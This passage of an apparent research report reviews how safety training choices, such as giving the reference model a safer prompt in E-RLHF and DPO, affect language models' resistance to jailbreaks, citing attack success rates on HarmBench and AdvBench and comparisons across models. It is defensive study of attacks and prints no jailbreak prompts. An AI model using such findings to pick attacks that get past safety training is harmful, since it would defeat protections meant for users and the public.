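The KL penalty can work against safety training if the reference model itself answers harmful requests. Su and colleagues propose a small change that they call E-RLHF. For a harmful prompt x, the reference model receives a safer version of the prompt, x_s, while the policy still receives the original. The objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s) )

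The dot stands for all possible answers. The optimal policy has the same form as before, except that it starts from the reference model's answers to the safer prompt:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x_s) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In the spyware example with β at 0.5, ordinary RLHF raises the rate of declining from 20% to 65%. Suppose the reference model would decline 70% of the time if the prompt also asked for an ethical answer. Adding that request to the reference model's prompt during training raises the optimal rate to 95% with the same reward and β, and users don't have to add anything to their own prompts.

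The same substitution works in DPO, where it changes only the reference probabilities in the loss. Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to identify the harmful prompts in a public preference data set. For only the reference model, they added a sentence before each of those prompts asking for an ethical answer. The table gives the average success rate over plain requests and the ten jailbreaks.

| Training | HarmBench | AdvBench |
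|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| DPO with the safer reference prompt | 37.0% | 20.9% |

On HarmBench, the change reduced the jailbreak success rate by 5 points, twice as much as DPO itself had, and every jailbreak worked less often than it did against ordinary DPO. But the most effective attack on AdvBench still worked 53% of the time, down from 61%. The general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10 but stayed above the SFT model's 6.3.

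Adding the sentence to every prompt made the model less safe than adding it only to harmful ones, so the method depends on identifying harmful prompts. The helpfulness score doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Su and colleagues motivate the change with a proof that, under certain assumptions, a strong enough attacker will probably find a jailbreak. One assumption is that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, however unlikely. E-RLHF makes these answers rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the assumption still holds.

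### Why do some newer models resist more attacks?

In their review *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average success rate was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17% on o1-mini. But it was 62% on both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, so newer models weren't always more robust.

Here too, the ranking depends on the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have almost the same average attack success rate, 23% and 24%. But one attack succeeded 80% of the time on Claude and 27% on Gemini, while another succeeded 1% of the time on Claude and 64% on Gemini.

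Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better data curation, training in several stages and red-teaming. They tried to rule out another explanation, that newer models had seen HarmBench during training, by fine-tuning two older 7B models on it. This lowered the average attack success rate from about 60% to 32%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini averaged 20%, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to better training.

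The experiment supports a weaker claim, that fine-tuning on a single benchmark closed about 70% of the gap between the older and newer models and helped almost as much on new requests chosen to have little overlap with HarmBench. The remaining 12 points of the gap could come from preference training, but also from model size, pretraining or separate safety filters. The figures may contain an error, because the paper gives the same 13 success rates for one fine-tuned model on HarmBench as for the other on the new requests.

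### Which of the five choices lack a controlled test?

The effect of the stopping rule has the least evidence, since none of these studies compared how often jailbreaks succeeded at several points in the same training run. Liu and colleagues tracked a GRPO run and found that dependence on the chat template grew during the first 40 steps and then shrank, while over-refusal kept rising until about step 100. Stopping early or late could therefore leave a model with different weaknesses, but Liu and colleagues didn't run the three automated attacks at each point.

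No controlled experiment has tested how the strength of the KL penalty, β, affects resistance to jailbreaks when the reward is based on preferences. Su and colleagues changed the reference prompt rather than β. Shen and colleagues varied β and tested jailbreaks, but they rewarded the model's confidence.

Studies have only partly tested how reward design affects resistance to jailbreaks. Pandit and colleagues compared two designs and two penalty weights, but they scored the answers with the same classifier they had used in training. Liu and colleagues compared two optimizers, PPO and GRPO, while keeping the reward fixed, but no study in this report trained models with PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs and then attacked both with jailbreaks.

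The evidence for an effect on jailbreak resistance is strongest for preference data, at least for its volume, its variety and the addition of harmless requests. The effect of who makes the judgments is still untested, because none of these experiments had people and AI models judge the same pairs and then compared how well the resulting models resisted jailbreaks. Such a test would also need more than the 100 prompts that several of these studies used. Researchers would need about 700 prompts per model for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the defense rate from 90% to 85%.
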